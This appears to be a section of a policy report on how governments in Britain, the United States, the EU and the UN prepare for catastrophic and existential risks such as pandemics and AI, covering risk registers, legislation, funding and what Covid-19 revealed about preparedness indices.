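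The large sums also went to particular hazards. Even the all-hazards plan of 2025 gave prominence to £4.2 billion for flood and coastal defences over three years and more than £1 billion for high-containment laboratories. By July 2026, according to Defence Online (2026), the government had committed £1.83 billion to a Network of National Biosecurity Centres and around £1 billion to health protection for future pandemics. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative in October. By comparison, the Cabinet Office's report lists £3.5 million in 2026/27 to strengthen resilience leadership in the five local areas, and up to £2.5 million to help charities prepare for emergencies.

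These figures alone are weak evidence of the government's priorities. Eleven officials will always cost less than a laboratory, and high-containment laboratories also deal with ordinary human and animal diseases, so only part of the spending bears on extreme risks. But £1.83 billion would have paid for Ord's three lines of defence for about 220 years, so cost can't be why ministers didn't adopt them. More likely, departments wanted to keep control of their own plans and too few people outside government pressed for the post.

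### What the national risk assessment leaves out

Most of the broad reforms depend on the National Security Risk Assessment, because departments write their plans for the risks it describes. The National Risk Register is its public version. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard within the next five years, but look only two years ahead for attacks because such threats change quickly. They describe a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, excluding "highly unlikely extremes".

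There are good reasons for working this way. According to an official description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), each scenario must be challenging yet plausible and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Using this kind of scenario for every risk also stops officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. And a hospital or a county council can't sensibly plan for the end of the world. But human extinction has no historical precedent and there is very little data on it, so it is hard for an extreme risk to meet that standard of evidence even if the risk is real.

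The short horizon makes extreme risks look smaller still. If Ord's one in ten chance of an AI catastrophe were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 0.5 per cent over five years, which falls in the second-lowest of the register's five likelihood bands. His one in 30 for engineered pandemics would be about 0.07 per cent over the two years officials use for attacks, well inside the lowest band (below 0.2 per cent). Ord wouldn't spread the AI risk evenly, since most of it depends on when people build much more capable systems, and an official who expected them soon would use a higher figure. With either figure, somebody has to decide that the scenario is plausible enough to assess.

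Once a risk is in the register, the scoring can hide how bad it might become. The impact scale stops at 5, or "catastrophic", and the 2026 register gives that score to both a pandemic and a major loss of drinking water. A disaster with a 10 per cent chance of killing one person in a hundred has the same expected number of deaths as one with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Both would score 5 for impact, but the first would be three bands higher for likelihood. An official who read only the chart would worry about the first, which a longtermist would find far less worrying than the second.

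The government has partly dealt with the short horizon by publishing a second document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, alongside the action plan in July 2025. The analysis covers 26 longer-term risks, including the effects of AI and the spread of engineering biology. It uses workshops and imagined futures instead of numerical probabilities, and suggests that readers think through how a scenario might develop over 20 years or more. This is close to the futures analysis that researchers at Cambridge had asked for.

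However, the analysis defines a chronic risk as a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. A sudden emergency in 2040, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system escaping human control, is too far off for the register and too abrupt to fit the usual idea of a chronic risk. Officials must show how chronic risks could make acute ones worse, which helps somewhat, but the acute risk they start from is still a reasonable worst case within the next few years.

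### AI and engineered pathogens in the 2026 register

The 2026 register, published on 14 July, covers pandemics at length. The UK Government's guide puts the chance of a pandemic from "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, at 5 to 25 per cent within five years, and assumes that up to half the population would have symptoms. Before Covid-19 the equivalent scenario was based on influenza, but the Cabinet Office says planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. In 2021 Ord pointed out that an earlier register had put deaths from emerging infectious diseases at no more than 100. The 2026 register is an improvement, and it covers some unforeseen hazards as well as known ones.

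Plans for disease X would presumably be of some use against an engineered pathogen. But the guide does not distinguish a disease that spreads by chance from one that somebody has designed to kill or released in several cities at once. The register groups deliberate biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, which have three entries. The guide's chart puts one of these entries in the top row for impact, but rates it less likely than a national power cut.

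Biological policy outside the register is more specific. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* for 2025–26 treats accidental and deliberate threats separately from natural ones, and warns that accidental releases become more likely as the number of high-containment laboratories grows.

The guide has no separate emergency scenario for AI. It lists AI as a chronic risk that makes other risks worse, chiefly by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's own AI risk register covered loss of control.

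The new edition appeared in July. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced additions that included cyber attacks on water companies, data centres and police systems, but not loss of control. These are also much smaller disasters than the ones Ord has in mind. The register rates the new cyber attacks as moderate, with at most 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

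It matters which register a risk appears in. The Cabinet Office measures national preparedness against planning assumptions that come from the reasonable worst cases, so it has no obvious reason to test the country's response to a scenario that only the science department holds. (The government keeps a few sensitive risks out of the public register, and the classified assessment may go further on AI.)

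Several of the year's changes also follow recent events. "Digital resilience failure" draws on the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disabled computers around the world in July 2024, and the entry on power cuts now includes lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from other people's accidents is sensible, but *Future Proof* had warned that the government tended to prepare for the previous crisis rather than the next one.

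The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method of the national risk assessment, partly to consider more than one scenario for each risk, and expects to apply what it learns from 2027. Advocates who want general resilience planning to cover extinction could use the review to ask for an extreme scenario for the few risks that might become global. That would be a far smaller request than asking for a chief risk officer, and it would affect the plans that departments already have to write.

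### Who deserves the credit?

Officials attribute most of the changes to disasters and public inquiries. According to the UK Government, the 2025 action plan came out of a resilience review that responded to the Covid-19 Inquiry and the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London. Ministers cite the threat from Russia as the reason for the home defence programme. These explanations are probably true, but officials would have reason to give them even if they were incomplete, because a government has to respond publicly to an inquiry's recommendations and nobody expects ministers to credit think tanks.

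The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is fairly cautious about its own influence, describing its role as giving government expertise and "extra hands". It says that the government and other organisations have made substantial progress "in the wake of Covid-19 and extraordinary AI progress such as ChatGPT", which also credits events first. On either account, the advocates had proposals ready when a crisis made ministers receptive.

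The dates limit how much can be credited to *Future Proof*. Britain's first Biological Security Strategy appeared in 2018, three years before the report. When the report came out, its co-author Angus Mercer said that the government had already committed itself to an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a review of biosecurity. *Future Proof* may well have influenced the contents of those documents, but it can't be the reason they exist. The AI Safety Institute came nearly two and a half years after the report and only a year after the release of ChatGPT, which had made AI a subject for every government.

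The broad proposal is a useful test because a chief risk officer was the request most closely associated with the advocates, and it failed. The advocates may have influenced the Lords committee, which could only advise but recommended a chief risk officer after receiving Ord's evidence. Their influence is uncertain because companies and other countries already used the three lines of defence, and the Institute for Government also recommended them.

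The advocates may still have achieved something. They kept pressing their case, for example in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which directed officials to the costed recommendations in *Future Proof*. A think tank can also change the wording of a strategy or supply someone to run a new team without leaving much public trace. Their influence would be easier to detect if the government had adopted an unusual request. A £3 million Treasury prize for clinical metagenomics, announced soon after June 2021, would have been hard to explain without *Future Proof*. Better preparation for pandemics is weaker evidence because many people wanted it.

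Independent observers have said most about the latest change, on AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects their explanations from December 2026. The *Financial Times* said AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office in July. The journalist Tom Ough wrote that it took a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and a letter from officials at the AI Security Institute, to get him "truly exercised".

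In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already promised a cross-government programme against cyber attacks and work on how to contain rogue AI agents. The Infosecurity report says he also promised to amend a cyber security bill to protect organisations from loss of control. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that ministers would only "consider" or "explore" most of this, with no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

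The letter suggests that a targeted measure can be worth more than it first appears, because a government that creates an expert body for one hazard also gets officials who can warn the Prime Minister about it directly. Outside campaigners can't count on doing that. If *Future Proof* helped to bring about the AI Security Institute, it deserves a share of the credit for what the institute's letter achieved. The officials who designed the institute in 2023 are best placed to know whether it did, and a researcher could ask them whose proposals they were reading at the time.

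## What did the United States, the European Union and the United Nations adopt?

Most of the British reforms were ministerial decisions, which later ministers can reverse without a vote in Parliament. American advocates got an Act of Congress, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 and requires the federal government to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction. It is probably the clearest success for broad measures in any large country, although most of its requirements are for reports and plans.

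### What the Act requires

The Act grew out of a Senate bill by Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, which would have set up an interagency task force to study how the government should prepare. Kaushik (2022), in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, supported the bill by noting that Covid-19 had cost the United States about 250 times the $65 billion that the White House thought it needed to help prevent the next pandemic. That comparison supports spending money on pandemics, but the task force would have conducted studies. Kaushik expected critics to call it unnecessary bureaucracy, and replied that the stakes were too high to take chances.

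The final version, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorisation act, has no task force. It assigns the duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must coordinate with officials across the government, including the President's national security adviser and the head of NASA. The next table sets out the duties in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code.

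| Duty | Who has to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk | Secretary of Homeland Security | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add an annex to each federal interagency operational plan, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe | Secretary of Homeland Security | None |
| Run an exercise to test the strategy | FEMA administrator | One year after the annex |
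| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary of Homeland Security | One year after the exercise |
| Recommend further action and new powers to Congress | Secretary of Homeland Security | None |

The annex is the part most likely to protect people, but it has no deadline. If the department never writes it, the deadlines for the exercise and the second report never start. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the work, and it provides no money and no penalty for being late.

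Congress's requirements for the annex are impressive, though. Planners must assume that a catastrophe has knocked out several levels of critical infrastructure, possibly including power, water, transport, communications and hospitals. They must also assume that state and local governments are also knocked out or barely working, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions go far beyond the reasonable worst cases that British planners use. Congress therefore specified the size of the disaster, which advocates of general resilience often forget to do. Under the U.S. Code, the first report also had to include a comprehensive list of threats, even those with a very low likelihood.

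### RAND's assessment

The department asked RAND to carry out the assessment, and RAND published it in October 2024, ten months after the report to Congress was due. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing research on six hazards. Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, but Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was good enough for reliable estimates of only two of the six hazards, supervolcanoes and asteroids or comets.

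| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Severe pandemics | Strong evidence that natural ones will increase, little evidence about accidents or engineered ones | Rising |
| Severe climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Rising |
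| Supervolcanoes | One super-eruption in about 15,000 years | Constant |
| Asteroids about 3 km wide | One impact in about 10 million years | Constant or falling |

Figures like these allow a rough check on Ord's estimates. One super-eruption in 15,000 years is about a 0.67 per cent chance per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for supervolcanoes therefore implies that about one super-eruption in 67 would be an existential catastrophe. People can debate whether that share is too high, but they cannot run the same check on his much larger estimates for AI and engineered pandemics.

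Willis and colleagues based their recommendations on how far the harm from each hazard would spread and how good the evidence is. Small asteroids, the local effects of a huge eruption and hurricanes made worse by climate change are fairly well understood, and a large country could cope with them. The government could start on these now with its existing planning systems. The other hazards would require new responses, new ways of managing deep uncertainty and stronger institutions, including international ones.

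Willis and colleagues wanted to match the method to the hazard, but they also wanted a portfolio that emphasised, as far as possible, actions that address several risks. They thought that social resilience, government capacity and civil defence would help with many of the six hazards and possibly all of them, whereas a spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid is useful for little else. Such a portfolio should cost less overall and might reduce some unanticipated risks. This advice fits co-author Robert Lempert's preference for robust strategies.

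Their treatment of AI is harder to reconcile with this. They listed ways to make AI systems safer and to oversee them, but under response and recovery they wrote "not applicable" because the possible outcomes were too uncertain. Yet they also warned that AI could destabilise critical infrastructure, and backup power or food stocks would help after such a failure, whatever its cause.

Another difficulty is their advice to develop plans where the evidence is adequate. This is sensible for any single hazard, since a plan based on guesses may be useless. But across all six, the evidence is best for natural hazards, which contribute almost nothing to Ord's total, so a department that followed only this advice would write its most detailed plans for the smallest existential risks. Willis and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending scenario planning, games and exercises for AI and deliberately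 caused pandemics, where better evidence may never arrive.

The literature search also ended in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the findings on AI were already becoming outdated when they were published. Under the Act, the next report isn't due until December 2033.

### Global Shield and the rest of the Act

Congress passed the Act before Global Shield, Sepasspour's lobbying group, was launched, so the group can't take credit for it. Global Shield has mostly worked to get the government to carry the Act out. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, six Founders Pledge members and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave $550,000 to fill an urgent funding gap and allow the launch. The $2.32 million from Open Philanthropy brings the total from these two sources to about $2.9 million, a small budget for influencing two governments.

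In September 2024, 21 months after the Act passed, Global Shield brought members of Congress together with people from FEMA, RAND and other organisations to discuss how to implement it. RAND's assessment came out soon afterwards, and Founders Pledge describes it as the basis for the department's report to Congress. It is unclear whether the department has since written any of the annexes, or whether FEMA has run the exercise.

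Global Shield's most concrete result is the continuity review it worked with Congress to require. Founders Pledge considers the existing plans outdated and regards adequate ones as the first step towards resilience to all hazards. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which funds Global Shield, and it doesn't show whether Congress would have ordered the review anyway. The request still seems well chosen, because reviewing plans costs little, nobody has much reason to oppose it, and a government that can't keep working in a disaster can't carry out any of its other plans.

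### The retreat from all-hazards planning

The United States adopted an all-hazards approach to emergencies before advocates of existential-risk reduction asked for one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), President Carter made FEMA responsible for both emergency management and civil defence in 1979, with an all-hazards approach to emergencies of every size. The following year he had it set up a processing centre for the thousands of Cubans arriving in Florida by boat, a task that did not involve a natural hazard. In 2023 FEMA helped with 84 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters, and over 2022 and 2023 it was also deployed 11 times for incidents outside the main disaster law.

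President Trump set out to change this on 18 March 2025. In the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), he declared that state and local governments, and even individuals, were best placed to manage preparedness. He also gave his national security adviser a list of tasks:

- publish a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days;
- review policy on critical infrastructure within 180 days and recommend how to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach";
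- review policy on keeping the government running, also within 180 days;
- review policy on preparedness and response within 240 days and recommend how to "move away from an all-hazards approach";
- coordinate a National Risk Register within 240 days, to guide intelligence work, investment and the federal budget.

The order asked for reviews and recommendations, so it did not by itself abolish all-hazards planning. Planning can also be both "risk-informed" and "all-hazards". British officials, for example, rank risks by likelihood and impact, then build capabilities that would help with several of them. A risk register could have pleased advocates, who want governments to compare the worst hazards side by side. But Trump limited this one to natural and malign risks to infrastructure, related systems and their users. Read literally, that leaves out accidents, such as a pathogen escaping from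 a laboratory or a developer losing control of an AI system.

The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* in June 2026, about a year late. In it, officials concluded that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility", and their main evidence was that disasters keep costing taxpayers more. That is weak evidence against planning for many hazards together, because costs could rise for other reasons, such as more people building houses in places that flood or burn. The complaint seems to be largely about who pays. Officials objected that states had relied too heavily on federal grants for predictable disasters, and they wanted the federal government to concentrate on events that no state could manage alone.

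A global catastrophe is that sort of event, so the new federal role could have suited advocates well. But the strategy also calls for risk estimates based on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It does not discuss pandemics or nuclear war, and it mentions AI only as something to build and use. It does include plans for catastrophic-incident exercises and better protection against space weather. It contains no budget or deadlines, and the risk register, due the previous November, had not yet been published.

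This puts the White House at odds with the Act. Congress told planners to list even very unlikely threats and to prepare for a disaster in which states can barely function, but the White House now wants to set extreme scenarios aside and make states responsible for more. Congress and the White House do agree that people should rely less on government relief. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the Secretary still has to produce the annexes. That requirement may have little practical effect, because the annexes have no deadline and an administration that thinks extreme scenarios are fantastical has little reason to hurry.

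Executive policy can also disappear quickly. Trump ordered his officials to review documents including a memorandum on critical infrastructure that was less than a year old and one on continuity that President Biden had signed on his last full day in office. An advocate who had spent years getting a sentence into either memorandum might have had to start again.

### What happened to FEMA

Trump had also suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form, and in January 2025 he set up a council to review it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the council's final report, approved on 7 May 2026, recommends changes well short of dissolution. These include moving staff out of Washington while reducing their number, and raising the damage threshold for federal help in rebuilding public facilities. States would get a lump sum soon after a disaster, based on the type of hazard and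 the number of people affected, instead of claiming back their costs building by building. Survivors whose homes were uninhabitable would get a single direct payment.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward relief and ignore preparedness, and one of the council's proposals could help with this problem. The council wants the federal share of some costs to vary so that states that prepare get more help, which would give governors a financial reason to prepare even if no voter noticed. However, the council did not discuss the future of federal grants that states use to reduce risks before a disaster, although Healy and Malhotra's evidence would suggest spending more on them.

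Most of this concerns who pays after hurricanes and floods, and none of it was designed with extinction in mind. It matters for global catastrophes because FEMA has to lead the exercise that the Act requires, and the same staff would have to respond to any catastrophe. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that recent staff cuts made FEMA's existing shortages worse. By one outside group's count, most of the 11,700 public comments supported keeping FEMA's capacity.

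Trump could adopt some of the proposals without Congress, including the new damage thresholds, but many of the grant changes would probably need legislation. A House committee approved a large reform bill in September 2025, but the Senate had no matching bill when the council reported. The council wants to phase in its changes over two or three years. FEMA may therefore spend much of the decade reorganising, and that would be a poor time to ask it to plan for a disaster larger than any it has faced.

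### American measures against particular hazards

Congress has not passed a comparable law on frontier AI, so states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a licence, so a developer can release a system it has described as risky, provided it is honest about the risk and follows its published procedures.

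Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. A targeted law therefore depends on a general crisis agency to receive the warning and to have someone who can understand it.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, though New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. Trump has tried to discourage such laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He can't repeal them by executive order, but Congress could override them. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary, so breaking it would not be illegal.

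DNA synthesis screening has a weaker legal basis. In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. Because this was a condition of federal funding, it did not cover other buyers, who might well include a person planning an attack. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new framework.

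Founders Pledge reports that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit it has supported, released a free, open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism and is looking for gaps in current practice. Suppliers therefore have one less excuse for not screening orders, but a careless supplier can still ignore the tool.

### The European Union and the United Nations

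The European Commission adopted all-hazards planning in its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, eight days after Trump told his officials to move away from such planning. The strategy lists 30 actions for emergencies of every kind, including stockpiles, joint exercises and advice to households to keep supplies for at least 72 hours. It is a policy statement that doesn't bind member states. Its practical effect depends mostly on older arrangements, above all the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, which has a legal basis, a budget and a reserve of equipment such as firefighting aircraft. Countries have requested help through the mechanism for forest fires, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.

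The EU's AI Act is much more forceful. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have to test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these companies and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined as much as $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The powers are too new to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

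At the United Nations, neither approach has produced binding rules. The Secretary-General proposed an Emergency Platform that would bring governments, agencies and companies together after a shock that affected much of the world. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, member states asked him to develop procedures for this but did not want a permanent institution. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence every year. The panel can't tell any government or company what to do, but it has regular work, whereas the platform would exist only once a crisis had started.

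### Durable law and action

The next table compares the main measures. "Binding" here means that somebody has a legal duty, whether or not anybody enforces it.

| Measure | Broad or targeted | Whom it binds | Money | What it has led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Broad | Homeland Security and FEMA | None of its own | RAND's assessment |
| US National Resilience Strategy | Broad, but hostile to extreme scenarios | Nobody outside the federal government | None of its own | Published in June 2026, with the risk register still to come |
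| California's frontier AI law | Targeted | Large AI developers | Existing state offices, plus developers' own spending | Reporting duties since January 2026 |
| US framework for DNA synthesis screening | Targeted | Researchers with federal funding | Falls on suppliers and buyers | Under revision since May 2025 |
| EU Preparedness Union Strategy | Broad | Nobody | Existing EU programmes | A list of 30 actions |
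| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Targeted | Companies that offer the models in the EU | The Commission's staff, plus companies' own spending | Power to fine since August 2026 |
| UN Emergency Platform | Broad | Nobody | None | Still a proposal |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Targeted | Nobody | Support from UN staff | An annual report on the evidence |

How long a measure lasts seems to depend more on who adopted it than on whether it is broad. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act survived a change of president and a White House that rejects much of the thinking behind it, because Congress had put it into law. The screening framework is highly targeted, yet one order reopened it. This is a reason for American advocates to prefer a modest statute to an ambitious presidential memorandum if they have to choose.

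Targeted measures have produced more action than broad ones, although the evidence comes almost entirely from AI. California and the EU impose duties on companies and can fine those that ignore them. The American Act assigns its duties to two officials, who answer to the president and face no penalty. Governments probably can't enforce broad measures with similar fines, since no company is responsible for a country's general lack of preparation.

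Advocates could copy the deadlines. An amendment giving Homeland Security a year to write the annexes would also determine when the exercise and the report on it are due. Another could require a new assessment every two or three years, so that Congress didn't have to wait until 2033 to replace findings on AI from a 2023 literature search. Both amendments would cost little and create no new office. Global Shield, which has friends in Congress and very little money, is well placed to request them.

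## Does general preparedness work when disaster comes?

New deadlines for plans are worthwhile only if the plans save lives when a disaster comes. The best evidence comes from Covid-19, which reached almost every country within a few months. Researchers had scored nearly all of them on preparedness shortly before.

### What the scores measured

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before China reported its first cases of Covid-19. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country, then grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories. Five of the categories are prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance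 with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers conditions that affect how a country copes with an outbreak but aren't preparations for one, such as political stability, infrastructure and public confidence in government.

Countries scored an average of 40.2 out of 100 on the Global Health Security Index, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). ContagionLive's *The Global Health Security Index* reported that the United States came top with 83.5, and Britain was also among the leaders. Public documents can show that a country has a plan, but not whether the plan is any good. The scores still had some meaning. Researchers writing for PHCC, New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, found that before Covid-19 the share of deaths from communicable diseases fell by 4.8 per cent for every ten points on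 the index.

### Why the Covid-19 studies disagree

The first results counted against the index, but the correlation between scores and deaths changed as the pandemic went on. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which followed deaths until July 2020, found that countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths per million people (a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1). Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major EU countries and the United Kingdom and found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021, when countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

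Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, attempted a fairer comparison of 177 countries, using estimates through September 2021. They separated how many people caught the virus from what share of infected people died. They adjusted the infection rates for winter weather, altitude, income and population density, among other things, and the death rates for age, body weight, smoking and several more. Then they tested whether the remaining differences between countries were associated with 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions.

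None of the preparedness indices had a meaningful association with the infection rate or with the share of infected people who died. Trust was associated with fewer infections, but not with the share who died. If the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 per cent. The same calculation for trust in government gives about 13 per cent. Bollyky and colleagues caution that a comparison of countries can't establish causes. About 61 per cent of the variation in infections also remained unexplained after accounting for both kinds of trust.

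A year later Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, got a different answer from 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, because these include people who died without a test. For each country they calculated a comparative mortality ratio:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate

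The index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11) before the adjustment for age and a negative one (−0.39) after it. The adjustment matters because countries with high scores tend to be rich, rich countries have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people. After also allowing for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower (the world average was 1.79).

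The data explain little of the difference between the two studies' results. Both took their main estimates from the same institute, and Ledesma and colleagues, who used a newer edition of the index, got nearly the same result with the old one. The choice of outcome is a more likely explanation. A country's death toll depends on how many people catch the virus and how many of those die. If preparedness helps a little with each, the effect might show up in total deaths but be too small to detect in either one alone. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for many more factors, and each adjustment could remove either a distortion or part of a real effect.

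The studies also depend on how unrecorded deaths were estimated. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that official figures included about 75 per cent of Covid-19 deaths in high-income countries and 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Better-prepared countries look worse on official figures partly because they count more of their dead. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, also attribute much of the apparent paradox to misclassified deaths, along with older populations and earlier outbreaks.

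Correcting for missing deaths creates its own problem, because modellers infer them partly from other facts about a country. A model may assign more hidden deaths to poor countries with weak health systems, which also score badly on the index, and this could itself produce an association between low scores and deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their 2023 analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, the association with the index disappeared. Their income-adjusted result also narrowly missed the strict threshold they had set because they were testing 57 measures (a p value of 0.0015 against a cut-off of 0.0009). Some of the researchers worked for NTI, which co-produces the index, as the GHS Index website acknowledges, though they published the sensitivity tests that weaken their case.

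Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided most of the guesswork by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the association weakened when they separated advanced economies from emerging ones, and in most years it wasn't statistically significant in either group. Splitting 59 countries in two makes a real effect harder to detect, and the sample has few poor countries. Even so, the result suggests that the index mostly measured how rich and well run a country already was.

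The 2023 results for separate parts of the index support the same conclusion. The next table shows some of the correlations with the age-adjusted ratio, before accounting for income. A negative number means that countries with better scores tended to have fewer deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 |
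| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths when Ledesma and colleagues switched to the other two sets of estimates. Jang and colleagues also found it important, along with early detection. Bollyky and colleagues did not, and they found no association with government effectiveness either, so even this finding is disputed.

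The common finding, if there is one, is that a trusted, competent government helps. That favours broad measures in Beckstead's original sense more than the plans and exercises advocates usually request. But it doesn't show that plans are useless, because the index mostly recorded whether they existed. The United States had the highest score of all but only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this partly to differing state policies, rules that delayed the use of diagnostic equipment, and mixed messages to the public.

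### Britain's influenza plan

Britain is a clear example of a country whose plan didn't fit the disaster that came. Pandemics had been near the top of the National Risk Register for years. According to *Responding to shocks* (2023), Tony Blair recalled a "panpanic" over influenza in 2005, when he was prime minister, and admitted he had tried to spend as little time and money on it as he could.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. Hallett concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and was inadequately prepared for the one that came. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It mainly covered how to cope with large numbers of sick and dead people, and included too little on stopping the spread. Officials hadn't prepared to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, and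 the strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Hallett also criticised the confusing arrangement of responsible bodies, groupthink among advisers, and a failure to act on the lessons of earlier exercises, including a 2016 rehearsal for an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus.

Most of the remedies she proposed were broad. She wanted:

- a single cabinet-level committee for preparedness across the whole system, with one group of senior officials to support it
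- risk assessments that consider a range of scenarios, with less reliance on a single reasonable worst case
- a UK-wide strategy for civil emergencies
- a national pandemic exercise at least every three years
- outside "red teams" to challenge official thinking
- an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and check it

The last of these resembles what Ord and the Lords committee had requested three years earlier, so the idea has support from a judge with no previous connection to existential risk. But Britain already had extensive arrangements for general emergency planning in 2020. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) explains that the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat coordinated planning for every kind of major emergency, while departments managed the particular risks assigned to them. Britain had an all-hazards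 office and still planned for the wrong virus, so advocates can't assume that a better office would have prevented the mistake.

Matt Hancock, then health secretary, made a related complaint to the Inquiry. *COVID*, an article on Britain's pandemic planning, reports that he described official doctrine as "to plan for the consequences of a disaster" and called this completely wrong because nobody had planned to stop the virus. The article considers his criticism true but incomplete. All-hazards planning is most useful for dealing with consequences, but contact tracing helps only against disease.

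### What SARS taught other countries

Some places had more suitable plans because they had already fought a similar virus. After SARS, another coronavirus, spread through parts of Asia in 2003, Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics the following year. On 31 December 2019 it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. South Korea had a bad outbreak of MERS in 2015 and then changed its rules so that laboratories could use new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, while Britain, with less than three times as many people, recorded over 70,000.

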